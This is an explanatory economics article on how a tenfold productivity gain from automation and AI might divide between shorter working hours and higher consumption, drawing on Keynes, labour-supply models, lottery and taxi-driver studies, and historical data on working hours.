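# What a tenfold productivity gain from automation would do to working time and consumption

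## Why might people expect a tenfold gain to mean a tenth of the work?

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. It rises when people get better machines, better methods or more knowledge, and in the industrial countries it has risen for about two centuries. People can use such a gain to consume more, work less, or do some of each. Since at least 1930, when the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour working week, economists have argued about which option people will choose.

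Automation, and artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, has revived the argument. The banker Jamie Dimon expects the working week to shrink to three and a half or four days within a few decades, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates has suggested a two-day week. The workplace researcher Dan Schawbel reports both predictions in *AI will not give you Fridays off* (2026) and thinks them almost certainly wrong. A blogger named Gabriel goes further than either, arguing that if AI makes people ten times as efficient, they should aim to cut their work in proportion, from forty hours a week to four.

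### What a tenfold gain makes possible

The case for the four-hour week rests on an identity, an equation that holds by definition:

output = labour productivity × hours worked

Suppose a worker puts in 40 hours a week and produces one unit of goods an hour. If automation raises that to ten units an hour, 40 hours of work no longer produces 40 units, so hours, output or both have to change.

| | Hours a week | Units an hour | Units a week |
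|---|---|---|---|
| Before the gain | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Whole gain taken as free time | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Half the old hours | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Whole gain taken as output | 40 | 10 | 400 |

With a tenfold productivity gain, people could work a tenth of the hours and consume as much as before, or work the same hours and consume ten times as much. The options in between are easy to overlook. For example, people could halve their hours and still consume five times as much.

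Anything outside that range needs a further explanation. People might work more than 40 hours because the pay has become so good. Or output might rise tenfold while the household that does the work gets little of it, because some output replaces worn-out machines, some builds new ones, and some goes to the army. Benjamin Friedman's *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (2015) gives United States figures for two of these uses. Replacing worn-out and obsolete capital took slightly less than 10 percent of gross domestic product in 1929 and just under 16 percent in 2013. Federal military purchases rose from just under 1 percent to somewhat under 5 percent. Together, the two increases took up roughly a tenth of national output, which families could not spend on themselves.

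Pensioners, children and the owners of the machines can also take a share of the goods. The identity holds for the economy as a whole and does not determine who gets them.

### How a person responds to a higher wage

Whether people would work as little as they could depends on how they respond to a higher real wage, which is what an hour's pay can buy. Someone who earns $20 an hour can buy four $5 sandwiches with an hour's pay. If the pay and the price both double, the real wage stays the same. If the pay stays at $20 and automation cuts the price to 50 cents, the real wage, measured in sandwiches, rises tenfold.

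A higher real wage has two opposing effects on working time. Each hour off means giving up more pay, which encourages people to work more (the substitution effect). But people are also richer and can afford more time off, which encourages them to work less (the income effect).

CORE Econ's *Doing the best you can*, a chapter in an online textbook, separates the income effect from the substitution effect using a student who has a 70-day summer break and can work in a shop for $90 a day. With the tastes the textbook assumes, the student works 36 days and earns $3,240. If the student is then given $1,000, a day off still means giving up $90, so only the income effect operates. The student works about five days fewer and spends about $550 more.

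If the gift falls through and a superstore instead offers $130 a day, the student works 40 days, four more than before, and earns $5,200. The income effect of the raise alone would have added about seven and a half free days. But each free day now means giving up $130 instead of $90, and this substitution effect removes about eleven and a half. The student could have worked just 25 days and consumed as much as in the original plan, just as someone could work a tenth of the hours after a tenfold gain, but chooses not to. Someone with different tastes might well choose the 25 days. The example shows that both effects exist, but not which is larger when the raise is far bigger than $40 a day.

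Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, expects AI to raise productivity so much that some two-earner households will be able to live on one wage and employers will run short of staff, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bezos says AI will create labor shortages, not unemployment* (2026). His prediction relies on the income effect, the tendency of people to work less as their incomes rise.

The student takes the price of everything in the shops as given. Economists call this partial equilibrium analysis, which studies one person or one market while holding all other prices and incomes fixed. This is often harmless. O'Reilly's *General Equilibrium* uses the example of a tax on hula hoops, which could ruin hula hoop sales but hardly affect the markets for cars, doctors' services or orange juice.

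General equilibrium analysis accounts for how all wages, prices, incomes and quantities adjust to each other. Macmillan's textbook chapter *General Equilibrium* illustrates it with the oil boom in Midland, Texas, and Williston, North Dakota. Oil companies needed drivers, so Walmart and FedEx had to pay their own drivers more or lose them. Housing ran short, and people outside the oil industry paid more for homes and ordinary services.

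People might expect a tenfold productivity gain to mean a tenth of the work because they apply partial-equilibrium reasoning about one worker to a whole country. If one worker's hourly pay rises tenfold, shop prices don't change, so that worker can buy the same goods with a tenth of the hours. But when nearly everyone produces ten times as much per hour, the prices of goods change, and so do wages, rents and the incomes of people who own the machines.

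### Keynes's fifteen hours

Keynes made the most famous version of the argument in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), which he wrote to counter the gloom of the Depression. He predicted that, barring major wars and major population growth, the standard of living in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He called the unemployment that machines were then causing a temporary phase, in which people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it.

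Keynes's argument that greater wealth would lead to more leisure depends on a distinction between two kinds of need. People feel absolute needs whatever their neighbours have, but feel relative needs only because satisfying those needs lifts them above their neighbours. He granted that relative needs may have no limit, since they rise with the general standard of living, but thought people might satisfy their absolute needs fairly soon and then prefer to spend their energy on other things.

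Keynes thought that people long used to toil would feel discontented without any work, so society should share out whatever work was left as widely as possible. He thought "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week" would do for that, at least for a good while. He did not calculate the fifteen hours as the time it would take to produce what people need.

Keynes expected people to be four to eight times better off than in 1930, as well as working a fifteen-hour week. Friedman puts the full-time American week in 1930 at 47 hours, about three times as long. To be eight times better off on a fifteen-hour week, people would therefore have to produce about 25 times as much per hour. Being four times better off would take a gain of about 12.5 times. A tenfold gain with a fifteen-hour week would give people a little over three times their old consumption. These sums are rough, since they leave out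 investment and changes in how many people work. Keynes belongs in the middle of the range, with those who expect both more leisure and more consumption, though he leaned hard towards leisure. Friedman finds that American output per head is roughly on course to reach eight times its 1930 level, but that the working week is nowhere near fifteen hours.

### Sharing out fewer hours

In April 2026, the economist Alex Tabarrok restated the case for the age of AI in Marginal Revolution's *AI, Unemployment and Work*. He asked readers to imagine that AI will cause 40 percent unemployment, and then to imagine that it will bring a three-day week. People dread the first and welcome the second, yet total working hours are roughly the same whether 60 percent of people work full hours or everybody works 60 percent of full hours. On this view, the difference is in how the hours are distributed. Tabarrok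 adds that American hours per worker have already fallen by about 40 percent since 1870 without a matching rise in unemployment.

The same arithmetic for a tenfold gain with output unchanged gives either half a day's work a week for everyone or full-time work for one person in ten. The three-day week and mass unemployment are equivalent only in hours, because the first gives everyone some wage while the second leaves two people in five with none. The comparison also assumes that the people without work could do the jobs of those who have it. Tabarrok concedes that AI might make some people unemployable, though he finds this harder to defend than the claim that it will make many people more productive, including many with fewer skills. His remedies are a dividend from AI and more public holidays. He told Nick Lichtenberg, in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*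 (2026), that less work could also mean a longer childhood or retirement, and that the transition could be bumpy.

In October, the economist Dean Baker (2026) put numbers on the same idea in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, a response to Gates, who had said that AI would take people's jobs. About 150 million American workers put in an average of 1,800 hours a year, or 270 billion hours in total. If AI raised productivity by a third, Baker wrote, the country could produce the same output in 180 billion hours, and a working year of 1,200 hours would keep everyone in a job.

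Baker's calculation is wrong because it takes a third off the hours. When productivity rises by a third, the hours needed for the same output fall from 270 billion to about 202 billion, which is 270 billion divided by 4/3. Getting down to 180 billion takes a gain of one half. The error matters more as the gain grows, and by Baker's method a doubling of productivity would reduce the hours needed to zero. A tenfold gain actually leaves a tenth of the hours, 27 billion, or 180 hours a year for each worker, about three and a half a week.

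Baker's point still holds after the correction. A gain of one third would allow a work year of 1,350 hours, close to the current German average of 1,330 that Baker gives. By working about as much as Germans do now, Americans could therefore absorb a productivity surge larger than almost any economist predicts.

Tabarrok and Baker are both describing an option rather than making a forecast, and the arithmetic shows that the option exists. Tabarrok writes about what policy could do with the hours. Baker holds output fixed to show that job losses need not follow, and he expects business interests to keep resisting shorter hours. The sociologist Juliet Schor urged a similar choice on a US Senate committee in *Statement by Juliet Schor* (2025), where she argued for a 32-hour week in response to AI.

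### The lump of labour

Many economists will see in Baker's subtitle, "Fewer Hours Mean More Jobs", the lump-of-labour fallacy, which is the belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so any work machines do is lost to people.

Arbital's *A quick econ FAQ for AI/ML folks concerned about technological unemployment*, a draft from 2017, gives the example of an economy that makes sausages in buns. A bun takes one unit of labour and a sausage takes two, so 30 people, each supplying one unit, make 10 meals. A new machine then doubles the productivity of sausage-making, so each meal takes two units of labour instead of three. If people still want exactly 10 meals, 20 workers can make them and 10 lose their jobs. But 30 people can now make 15 meals, and the standard prediction is that they will, after some workers move from making sausages to making buns.

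Farming is the FAQ's historical example. Nearly everyone once worked on the land, and about 3 percent do now. The rest still work, because people moved on to making clothes and furniture and eventually to providing services.

The FAQ leaves out a third outcome, in which all 30 people make the original 10 meals and each works two-thirds as long. The fallacy is to think that the invention by itself fixes the number of meals at 10 and throws 10 people out of work. Baker and Tabarrok instead claim, correctly, that 30 people who are content with 10 meals could share the work and go home early, so the charge mostly doesn't apply to them. It does apply to anyone who concludes that people will work a tenth of the hours because a tenth would be enough. That conclusion needs a reason why the number of meals should stay the same.

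### What the simple argument assumes

The step needs several other things to be true as well.

The most obvious assumption behind this expectation is that wants stay fixed, so that forty units a week are still enough after productivity has risen tenfold. A 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib gives the usual reply, that people who satisfy their old desires with less effort find new ones and keep working to meet them. Keynes's relative needs are another reason to doubt the assumption. If part of what people want is to have more than their neighbours, a gain that reaches all the neighbours does not satisfy that want.

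The argument also depends on all work being equally affected. Suppose the sausage machine raised productivity tenfold in sausage-making, which is two-thirds of the work, and baking stayed as it was. A meal would take 1.2 units of labour instead of 3, so the original 10 meals would need 12 units, or 40 percent of the old work rather than 10 percent.

A worker can cut a 40-hour week to four hours and keep the same standard of living only if the real hourly wage rises tenfold along with output. If the wage only doubles, the same standard of living takes 20 hours a week, and the rest of the gain goes to someone else.

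If people keep their hours and produce ten times as much, someone has to buy the extra goods. The Arbital FAQ cites the Great Depression, when factories sat unused and people who wanted to work had no jobs. If the extra goods don't sell, firms cut back, and total hours fall because some people lose their jobs.

Last, unlike most employees, the student with the summer break could choose how many days to work. In 2018 Schawbel surveyed 3,000 employees in eight countries, and 45 percent thought they could easily finish their work in five hours a day without interruptions, though many were working more than 40 hours a week. Asked how many days they would work if their pay stayed the same, 34 percent chose four, the most popular answer. Schawbel doubts that AI will bring a four-day week to most American workplaces, because when staff who used to process two reports can process three, managers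 tend to assign a fourth.

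## If every hour paid ten times as much, how long would people choose to work?

Whether wages would keep pace with output is a separate question, but assume that the whole gain reaches workers as pay and that every worker can choose her own hours. Someone who now earns $20 an hour, works 40 hours a week, has no other income and spends the full $800 would then earn $200 an hour at the same shop prices. She could buy as much as before by working four hours a week, but that would be only one of her options. How long she works would depend on her tastes, and economists have worked out fairly precisely which tastes lead to which working week.

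### When another hour stops being worth it

The worker keeps going as long as another hour is worth more to her than it costs her. Its worth depends on how much the hour pays and how much she values the things she could buy with the money. Its cost is effort and an hour of free time. Goods usually matter less to people the more they already have, and each further hour of work is usually harder to give up than the one before. So the benefit of another hour shrinks and its cost grows as the week goes on, and she stops where the two are equal:

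wage × value of extra consumption = cost of another hour

At $20 an hour, that happens after 40 hours.

Suppose a worker's pay rises from $20 to $200 an hour, and she still works 40 hours a week and spends the $8,000 she earns. An hour brings in ten times as much money, but she already has ten times as much to spend, so each extra dollar means less to her. If an extra dollar means exactly a tenth of what it did, the substitution and income effects cancel and she stays at 40 hours. If it means less than a tenth, the last hours of her week are no longer worth working and she cuts back. If it means more than a tenth, she works longer than before.

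If she now goes home after four hours, she still spends $800 a week, so an extra dollar is worth as much to her as before. A fifth hour would bring in $200. In her old job she was willing to work a fortieth hour for $20, when she was more tired and had much less time to herself. She would turn down ten times the money for an hour that is easier to give up only if $800 a week already bought practically everything she wanted.

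### Tastes that leave hours unchanged

To get from this condition to a number of hours, economists use a utility function, a formula that ranks combinations of consumption (c) and hours of work (h). The standard one in macroeconomics comes from King, Plosser and Rebelo (1988), in *Production, Growth and Business Cycles I*, who wanted a model in which the economy grows steadily and restricted people's tastes to make that possible. In their function, utility depends on the product

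c × v(h)

where v(h) gets smaller as hours get longer. One common version is log c + log v(h).

Because consumption multiplies the term for hours, a person who consumes ten times as much needs ten times as much extra consumption to make up for another hour of work. Written out, the compensation she needs is c × (−v′(h)/v(h)), where v′(h) is the rate at which v changes with hours. She stops working when this equals her wage, w. Since she lives on her wages alone, c is w × h, and the condition becomes

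w = w × h × (−v′(h)/v(h))

The wage appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, so it doesn't affect how many hours she chooses to work. With these preferences, if she worked 40 hours at $20 an hour, she would also work 40 hours at $2 or $200. At $200, she would consume ten times as much as at $20.

### Tastes that shorten the week

The main reason for using these preferences was that hours per American adult showed no trend after the Second World War. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, argued that postwar America is an exception, and that hours elsewhere and in earlier periods have fallen slowly as productivity rose. They looked for tastes that would make people reduce their hours at a constant rate while productivity grew at a constant rate, and proved that only one family of functions does this, provided that tastes themselves don't change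 over time. In that family, utility depends on

c × v(h × c^(ν/(1−ν)))

The hours parameter is ν (nu). When ν is 0, consumption drops out of the inner bracket and the formula is the one King and colleagues used. When ν is above 0, people find an hour of work more burdensome the more they consume, so the income effect outweighs the substitution effect. In the published version of the paper, Boppart and Krusell (2020) describe the difference as slight.

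If the wage rises by a factor g, hours change by a factor g^(−ν) and consumption by g^(1−ν). These changes fit the worker's budget, because consumption is wage times hours, and g × g^(−ν) is g^(1−ν). They also leave the quantity in the inner bracket unchanged. For example, with ν at 0.2 and a tenfold raise, consumption rises to 6.3 times its old level, which makes each hour weigh about 1.6 times as much. But hours fall from 40 to 25, and 25 hours at the new weight feel like 40 at the old one. The pay she needs for one more hour has risen tenfold, as her wage has, so she has no reason to change her hours again.

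The hours parameter is the share of the gain, in logarithms, that people take as time off. From a 40-hour week, a tenfold raise gives:

| Hours parameter (ν) | Hours a week | Consumption, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 times |
| 0.107 | 31 | 7.8 times |
| 0.2 | 25 | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 16 | 4.0 times |
| 1 | 4 | unchanged |

A comparison of 18 countries gives the ν of 0.107, and long-run trends in hours and productivity give the 0.2. The 0.4 row is roughly Keynes's forecast, which implies a ν between 0.35 and 0.45. This is about twice the value from the historical trends, and raising ν from 0.2 to 0.4 shortens the predicted week from about 25 hours to 16.

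With these tastes, hours keep falling as long as productivity grows. Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2023), in *Labor supply when productivity keeps growing*, accept this and study an economy in which hours drift towards zero. But with ν at 0.2, productivity would have to rise 100,000-fold to bring the working week down to four hours, which would take almost six centuries at 2 percent growth a year. People would by then be consuming 10,000 times as much.

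The formula gives the hours people work once the economy has adjusted, which could take a while. In one example that Boppart and Krusell solve exactly, people work longer than their long-run hours while the economy is still short of capital. Boppart and Krusell suggest this might help to explain the long hours in France and Germany after the war. A sudden tenfold jump could also leave a country short of machines, and the week would then stay above 25 hours for some time. In another of their examples, though, hours go straight to their long-run path.

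The proof shows that people must have a constant ν if hours, consumption and output are all to change at constant rates for ever, but it does not show that real people have one. If people value time more once they are comfortable, ν could rise with income, which would be a reasonable basis for expecting a much shorter week.

### The well-paid don't seem to work less

In *Who should work how much?*, Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2024) find that working hours barely differ between high-wage and low-wage people. Yet if higher pay makes people work less, well-paid people should already be working less than badly paid ones. With ν at 0.2, a surgeon on ten times a cleaner's hourly wage would work 25 hours to the cleaner's 40.

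They trace this partly to households' inability to fully insure themselves against bad luck, which forces many people with low wages and few savings to work long hours. In their model, perfect insurance would cut total hours by 7.7 percent and raise output per hour by 9.6 percent, presumably because the most productive people would do more of the work. That is some evidence against the idea that well-paid people naturally take more time off, but it is compatible with everyone working less as the whole country gets richer.

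Boppart and Krusell also reply that some people may earn a high wage only for a few years and work hard while it lasts, and that people who find work less of a burden may study more, earn more and work longer. They are not sure that better-paid people do work longer, since Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante found in 2014 that, among people who work, hours are slightly shorter for those on higher wages.

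They also mention a variant, which they call ad hoc, in which the burden of an hour's work depends on the country's average consumption instead of the worker's own. A worker who alone got a raise would then work the same hours, but if everyone got the same raise, everyone would work less. If people behave this way, studies that compare one worker with another will miss the effect that matters for a tenfold gain across a whole economy.

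### The four-hour week needs a fixed target

The claim that people will work a tenth of the hours corresponds to the bottom row of the table, where ν is 1. Boppart and Krusell exclude this case by assuming ν is below 1, because at 1 or above consumption would stay the same or fall as wages rise, and consumption has clearly grown.

A worker with a ν of 1 has a target income. If she wants $800 a week, she stops working once she has earned it, however high her wage. Economists would call this a wage elasticity of minus one, meaning that a 1 percent raise cuts her hours by 1 percent. Farber makes this connection in *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, which looks at New York taxi drivers. They are useful to study because they can decide each day when to stop.

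Some evidence suggests that taxi drivers work toward a daily income target. In *Labor Supply of New York City Cabdrivers* (1997), Camerer, Babcock and colleagues found that drivers worked significantly shorter days when hourly earnings were higher in two of three samples. Among inexperienced drivers, the elasticity of hours worked was about minus one. They concluded that these drivers set a loose income target for the day and quit when they reached it. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* examined how Singapore drivers responded when passengers cancelled bookings or failed to turn up, and also found that drivers behave as if they had a daily target.

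The largest dataset, however, supports the opposite conclusion. Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* used records of every New York cab trip from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers tended to work more when earnings were higher, whether or not they had expected the increase.

Thakral and Tô's *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points* (2021) offers a way to reconcile these findings. They estimate that drivers do work towards a reference level of income, but that this level adjusts with a lag when earnings differ from what the driver expected. Money earned late in a shift makes drivers much more likely to stop, while money earned earlier has less influence.

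Even the studies that find drivers work toward income targets give little support to the case for a four-hour week. They concern daily earnings, and one good day hardly changes a driver's lifetime income. For ν to be 1, the target would have to stay the same for years after a permanent raise. If Thakral and Tô are right, a driver whose fares rose tenfold permanently would come to expect the new income and raise the target closer to it.

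Permanent differences in pay would give better evidence. If most people worked only until they earned a fixed income, someone on $100 an hour would work a fifth as long as someone on $20, and a country twice as productive as its neighbour would have half the working hours. The 18-country comparison shows an effect about a tenth of that size.

### How fast extra consumption loses its value

A more specific function shows what kind of tastes would produce each row of the table. The economist Thomas MaCurdy proposed it in 1981, and it separates the pleasure of consuming from the burden of working:

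utility = (c^(1−σ) − 1)/(1−σ) − ψ × h^(1+1/θ)/(1+1/θ)

Here σ (sigma) is the consumption curvature. When consumption rises by 1 percent, the value of a little more consumption falls by about σ percent. θ (theta) is the Frisch elasticity, the percentage by which hours rise when the wage rises by 1 percent while the value of an extra dollar to the worker stays the same. ψ (psi) is a constant that sets how unpleasant work is overall.

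For this function, the rule for when to stop work is

w × c^(−σ) = ψ × h^(1/θ)

The worker lives on her wages, so w × h can replace c. Collecting the hours on one side gives

h^(σ+1/θ) = w^(1−σ)/ψ

so hours move in proportion to the wage raised to the power (1−σ)/(σ+1/θ). That power is −ν, which means that

ν = θ(σ−1)/(1+θσ)

With θ at 0.5 and σ at 1.75, the top of the fraction is 0.375 and the bottom is 1.875, so ν is 0.2. After the tenfold raise, the worker puts in 25 hours a week and spends about $5,050, which satisfies the stopping rule. An extra dollar is worth about a twenty-fifth of what it was, but an hour earns ten times as many dollars, so the pay for another hour is worth 40 percent of what it was. With these tastes, the burden of another hour is also 40 percent of what it was at 40 hours, so she stops at 25. If she stayed at 40 hours, the pay for the last hour would be worth only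 about 18 percent of the burden of working it, while if she stopped at four, the pay for the next hour would be worth a thousand times the burden.

Keeping θ at 0.5 and changing σ gives very different weeks after the same raise:

| Consumption curvature (σ) | Value of an extra dollar once consumption has doubled | ν | Hours a week | Consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 percent of before | −0.2 | 63 | 16 times |
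| 1 | 50 percent | 0 | 40 | 10 times |
| 1.75 | 30 percent | 0.2 | 25 | 6.3 times |
| 3 | 12.5 percent | 0.4 | 16 | 4.0 times |
| 28 | less than a millionth of 1 percent | 0.9 | 5 | 1.3 times |

Hours rise when σ is below 1, because the value of an extra dollar falls by a smaller factor than the wage rises, which makes an extra hour of work more worthwhile. If σ is 0, there is no income effect, and the worker would choose to work 126 hours a week, or 18 a day. Models without an income effect are popular for studying small tax changes, but they produce absurd results for a tenfold raise.

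At the other end, ν gets close to 1 only as σ grows without limit, because ν is always below 1 − 1/σ, no matter how willing people are to vary their hours (θ). With θ at 0.5, people would choose a five-hour week only if σ were 28. Someone with those tastes who got 10 percent more to spend would value an extra dollar about a fourteenth as much as before. Some people, such as monks, may have tastes like these, but the economy would look very different if most people did.

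More ordinary values give results in the middle of the table. In *Labor Supply*, Kimball and Shapiro used survey evidence on how people respond to a large wealth shock to estimate that θ is about 1. With that θ, a σ of 1.5 gives a ν of 0.2. Heathcote, Storesletten and Violante fitted MaCurdy's function to household data, and Boppart and Krusell calculate that their estimates imply a ν of 0.184, or a 26-hour week after a tenfold raise. Kimball and Shapiro start from the view that permanent wage changes don't affect hours, which means a ν of 0. These economists' values of ν therefore imply a week of roughly 25 to 40 hours.

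### When the gain arrives as a dividend

So far, the worker has received the gain through her hourly wage. Suppose instead that her wage stays at $20 and the gain comes as a weekly dividend, perhaps from shares in the machines or from the government. An hour off then costs her $20 in lost pay instead of $200, though she is just as rich. She has an income effect and no substitution effect to offset it, like the student who used a $1,000 gift to buy free days at the old price.

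Whether the gain arrives as wages or as a dividend makes a large difference to working hours. The worker with a σ of 1.75 and a θ of 0.5 chose 25 hours at $200 an hour. If she instead earned $20 an hour plus a dividend of about $4,540 a week, she could still work 25 hours and consume exactly as much. But under the same stopping rule she would work eight and a half hours, and consume 5.9 times as much as before automation rather than 6.3 times.

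Even someone with a ν of 0, who wouldn't change her hours for any raise, works less if she gets a dividend. With σ at 1 and θ at 0.5, she works 40 hours at $200 an hour. If she instead gets $20 an hour and a dividend of $7,200, which again lets her keep her old hours and income, she works 13 hours. A raise has two strong effects on her that cancel: being richer makes her want to work less, and earning more per hour makes her want to work more. The dividend makes her richer without raising her hourly pay, so only the first effect remains.

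This is a partial-equilibrium result for one household whose dividend doesn't depend on what it does. If everyone worked less, the machines would produce less and the dividend would shrink. Still, the result means that who receives the gain, and in what form, can change hours as much as people's tastes do. The income effect also matters in models of AI where the gains are far smaller than tenfold. In a simulation from *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026), total hours after 15 years are 2.31 percent higher with no income effect and 0.57 percent lower with a strong one. In the main scenario, with an income effect in between, hours dip by 0.07 percent and are back where they started after about four years.

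Lotteries are a good way to measure the income effect, since a win makes people richer without changing their wages. Golosov, Graber and colleagues linked American tax records to state lottery wins from 1999 to 2016 in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (2023). Each extra dollar of unearned income cut a household's earnings by about 50 cents. Its taxes fell by 10 cents, so its take-home pay fell by 40 cents and its consumption rose by 60 cents. The worker with a σ of 1.75 and a θ of 0.5 would give up 47 cents on the first dollar of a dividend, which is close.

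Other studies find smaller effects. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues (2017) estimated from Swedish lottery players that an extra dollar of unearned income reduces earnings by 17 cents at age 20 and only 4 cents at age 60. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in two American states that gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40 percent. People who received it worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, their partners cut back by a similar amount, and most of the time they gained went to leisure. Household earnings fell by about 29 cents for each dollar received. These families knew the money would stop after three years, so they probably reacted less than they would have to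 a permanent dividend.

Golosov and colleagues think some of the differences between their results and those of the European studies are real. They still found a larger effect when they measured earnings and winnings in the same way, and they warn against using one country's estimate in a model of another.

The results are also evidence on whether people work only until they reach a fixed income. A worker who wants $800 a week and no more would cut her earnings by a full dollar for every dollar of dividend, and would quit once the dividend reached $800. None of these studies finds an average response close to that.

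But one finding points to shorter hours. For every $100 of winnings, households in the bottom quarter of incomes reduced their annual earnings by $1.30, and those in the top quarter by $3.10. The richest group used more of each extra dollar to work less than to consume more. If poorer people would behave like the rich once they had the money, the income effect would strengthen as incomes rose, and a tenfold gain could shorten the week by more than the 0.2 row suggests. Evidence from lottery winners can't settle this, because their wages stay the same, whereas a worker on $200 an hour would also give up much more for each hour off.

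## How have people used past productivity gains?

Labour productivity has already risen tenfold in most of the rich world. The rise took about a century, and people did not cut their working hours to a tenth. *The World Economy* (2001), the economic historian Angus Maddison's compilation of long-run statistics, shows that output per hour rose more than tenfold between 1870 and 1998 in fifteen of sixteen rich countries. It rose 7.7-fold in Australia, which was the most productive of the sixteen in 1870.

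Britain comes closest to a tenfold gain, with productivity in 1998 at 10.8 times its 1870 level. If British workers had taken all of the gain as free time, their working year would have fallen from 2,984 hours to about 277. It actually fell by about half, to 1,489 hours, while output per head rose to almost six times its 1870 level.

| 1870 to 1998 | Output per hour | Hours a year per worker | Hours per head of population | Output per head |
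|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 10.8 times | 2,984 to 1,489 | down 45 percent | 5.9 times |
| Netherlands | 12.6 times | 2,964 to 1,389 | down 42 percent | 7.3 times |
| United States | 15.4 times | 2,964 to 1,610 | down 27 percent | 11 times |
| Germany | 17 times | 2,841 to 1,523 | down 43 percent | 9.8 times |
| France | 24 times | 2,945 to 1,503 | down 57 percent | 10 times |
| Japan | 49 times | 2,945 to 1,758 | down 43 percent | 28 times |

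Hours per head are all the hours worked in a country divided by its whole population, including children and pensioners. American workers cut their hours almost as much as British workers did, but so many more Americans took jobs that hours per head fell much less.

Workers in these six countries took between 0.13 (Japan) and 0.30 (the Netherlands) of the gain as shorter hours, as measured by the hours parameter ν. If people used another tenfold gain the same way, a 40-hour week would shrink to about 20 to 30 hours.

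Between 1931 and 2011, British output per person rose to 5.2 times its initial level and consumption per person rose to 4.7 times, according to Crafts (2021) in *The 15-Hour Week*. Over the same period, the average British man's working year fell from 2,500 hours to 1,840.

The Resolution Foundation, a British think tank, puts the average working week in 1850 at almost 65 hours, about twice today's. People took the free time first as shorter working days and then as Saturday afternoons off, which they got partly in return for turning up on Mondays. The five-day week and paid holidays came later. Crafts reports that British holidays grew from 2.2 weeks a year in 1931 to 5.8 weeks in 2011.

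The early figures for working hours are unreliable. Maddison's tables give exactly 2,945 hours a year for 1870 and 2,588 for 1913 in France, Finland, Norway, Sweden, Australia and Japan. Boppart and Krusell point out that the first data points are extrapolations for every country except Britain. DataHub's *Working Hours* summarises separate estimates by Michael Huberman and Chris Minns, in which typical workers in twelve rich countries worked 3,000 to 3,800 hours in 1870 and 1,400 to 1,800 in 2000. That is at least as large a fall, so the broad picture holds even though the 1870 differences between countries mean little.

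### Fewer hours per worker, more workers

Boppart and Krusell estimated that hours worked per person in 25 countries, including seven in Latin America, fell by 0.46 percent a year from 1870 to 1998. At that rate, hours halve in about 150 years. Since 1950 they have fallen slightly more slowly, by 0.40 percent a year.

Hours per adult stayed flat in postwar America, even though hours per worker outside farming fell by about 0.2 percent a year after 1970. This happened because a larger share of people had jobs. In Maddison's figures, that share rose from 41 percent of the population in 1973 to 49 percent in 1998. Over the same period, hours per worker fell by 6 percent and hours per head rose by 12 percent. Boppart and Krusell infer that hours per head will start falling again if the share of people in work stops rising.

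Much of the rise came from women, who also cut their housework. *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work* (Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues, 2025) combines time-use surveys from the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. From the 1960s and 1970s to the years since 2000, working-age women's weekly hours of work that counts towards national output rose from 16.5 to 23.1, while their housework and care fell from 38.9 to 28.9 hours. Men's hours of work that counts towards national output fell from 35.4 to 29.2, and their housework and care rose from 14.2 to 16.9 hours. In total, women and men each gained about three and a half hours of free time a week. The surveys do not match perfectly across years, but a flat line for paid hours clearly misses some of the change.

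More schooling and an ageing population explain little of the long fall in working hours. Boppart and Krusell report that the time Americans spent in class and studying at home rose by less than two hours a week between 1900 and 2005. Paid work fell from 27.7 to 23.0 hours a week per adult over the same years, so schooling could account for at most about two-fifths of the drop.

### Checking Tabarrok's figures

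In Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok cites a 40 percent fall in American working hours, from nearly 3,000 a year in 1870 to about 1,800 today. He told Lichtenberg that he based his calculations on Huberman and Minns. Maddison's series starts at a similar level, 2,964 hours, but ends lower, at 1,610. The end points probably differ because Maddison's recent American figure is derived from the weekly hours of production workers in private firms. A drop of 40 to 46 percent per worker looks sound.

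Tabarrok also writes that Americans spent about 30 percent of their whole lives working in 1870 and spend closer to 10 percent now. The second figure is about right, since Maddison's 791 hours per head in 1998 are 9 percent of all the hours in a year. But the same calculation for 1870 gives 12 percent. A person working 2,964 hours a year is at work for 34 percent of the year, so they would have to work for almost nine-tenths of their life to reach 30 percent. A man who worked from childhood until his death might have done so, but only 37 percent of the population had jobs in 1870. The true average was probably somewhat above 12 percent, because old censuses often missed women's unpaid work on family farms. For the population as a whole, work's share of life therefore fell by closer to a quarter than the two-thirds Tabarrok claims.

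### Rich and poor countries today

Comparing countries at one moment gives a second kind of evidence, and the productivity gap between rich and poor countries is well over tenfold. In *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2017) collected household surveys from 80 countries and focused on 49 where the surveys ran all year and asked people how many hours they had actually worked, in all jobs, in a recent week. Their data include unpaid work on a family farm but not cooking or child care.

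Adults in the poorest third of countries worked 28.5 hours a week on average. Those in the richest third worked 19.0 hours, a third less, and produced 16.5 times as much per hour. The slope of hours against productivity across all 49 countries corresponds to a ν of 0.15, or a 28-hour week after a tenfold gain.

Countries vary a lot around these averages. Adults in Italy, Spain, Belgium and France worked around 16 hours a week, while Americans worked 24.4, about as much as people in Malawi, Rwanda and Uganda. Cambodians worked almost 40.

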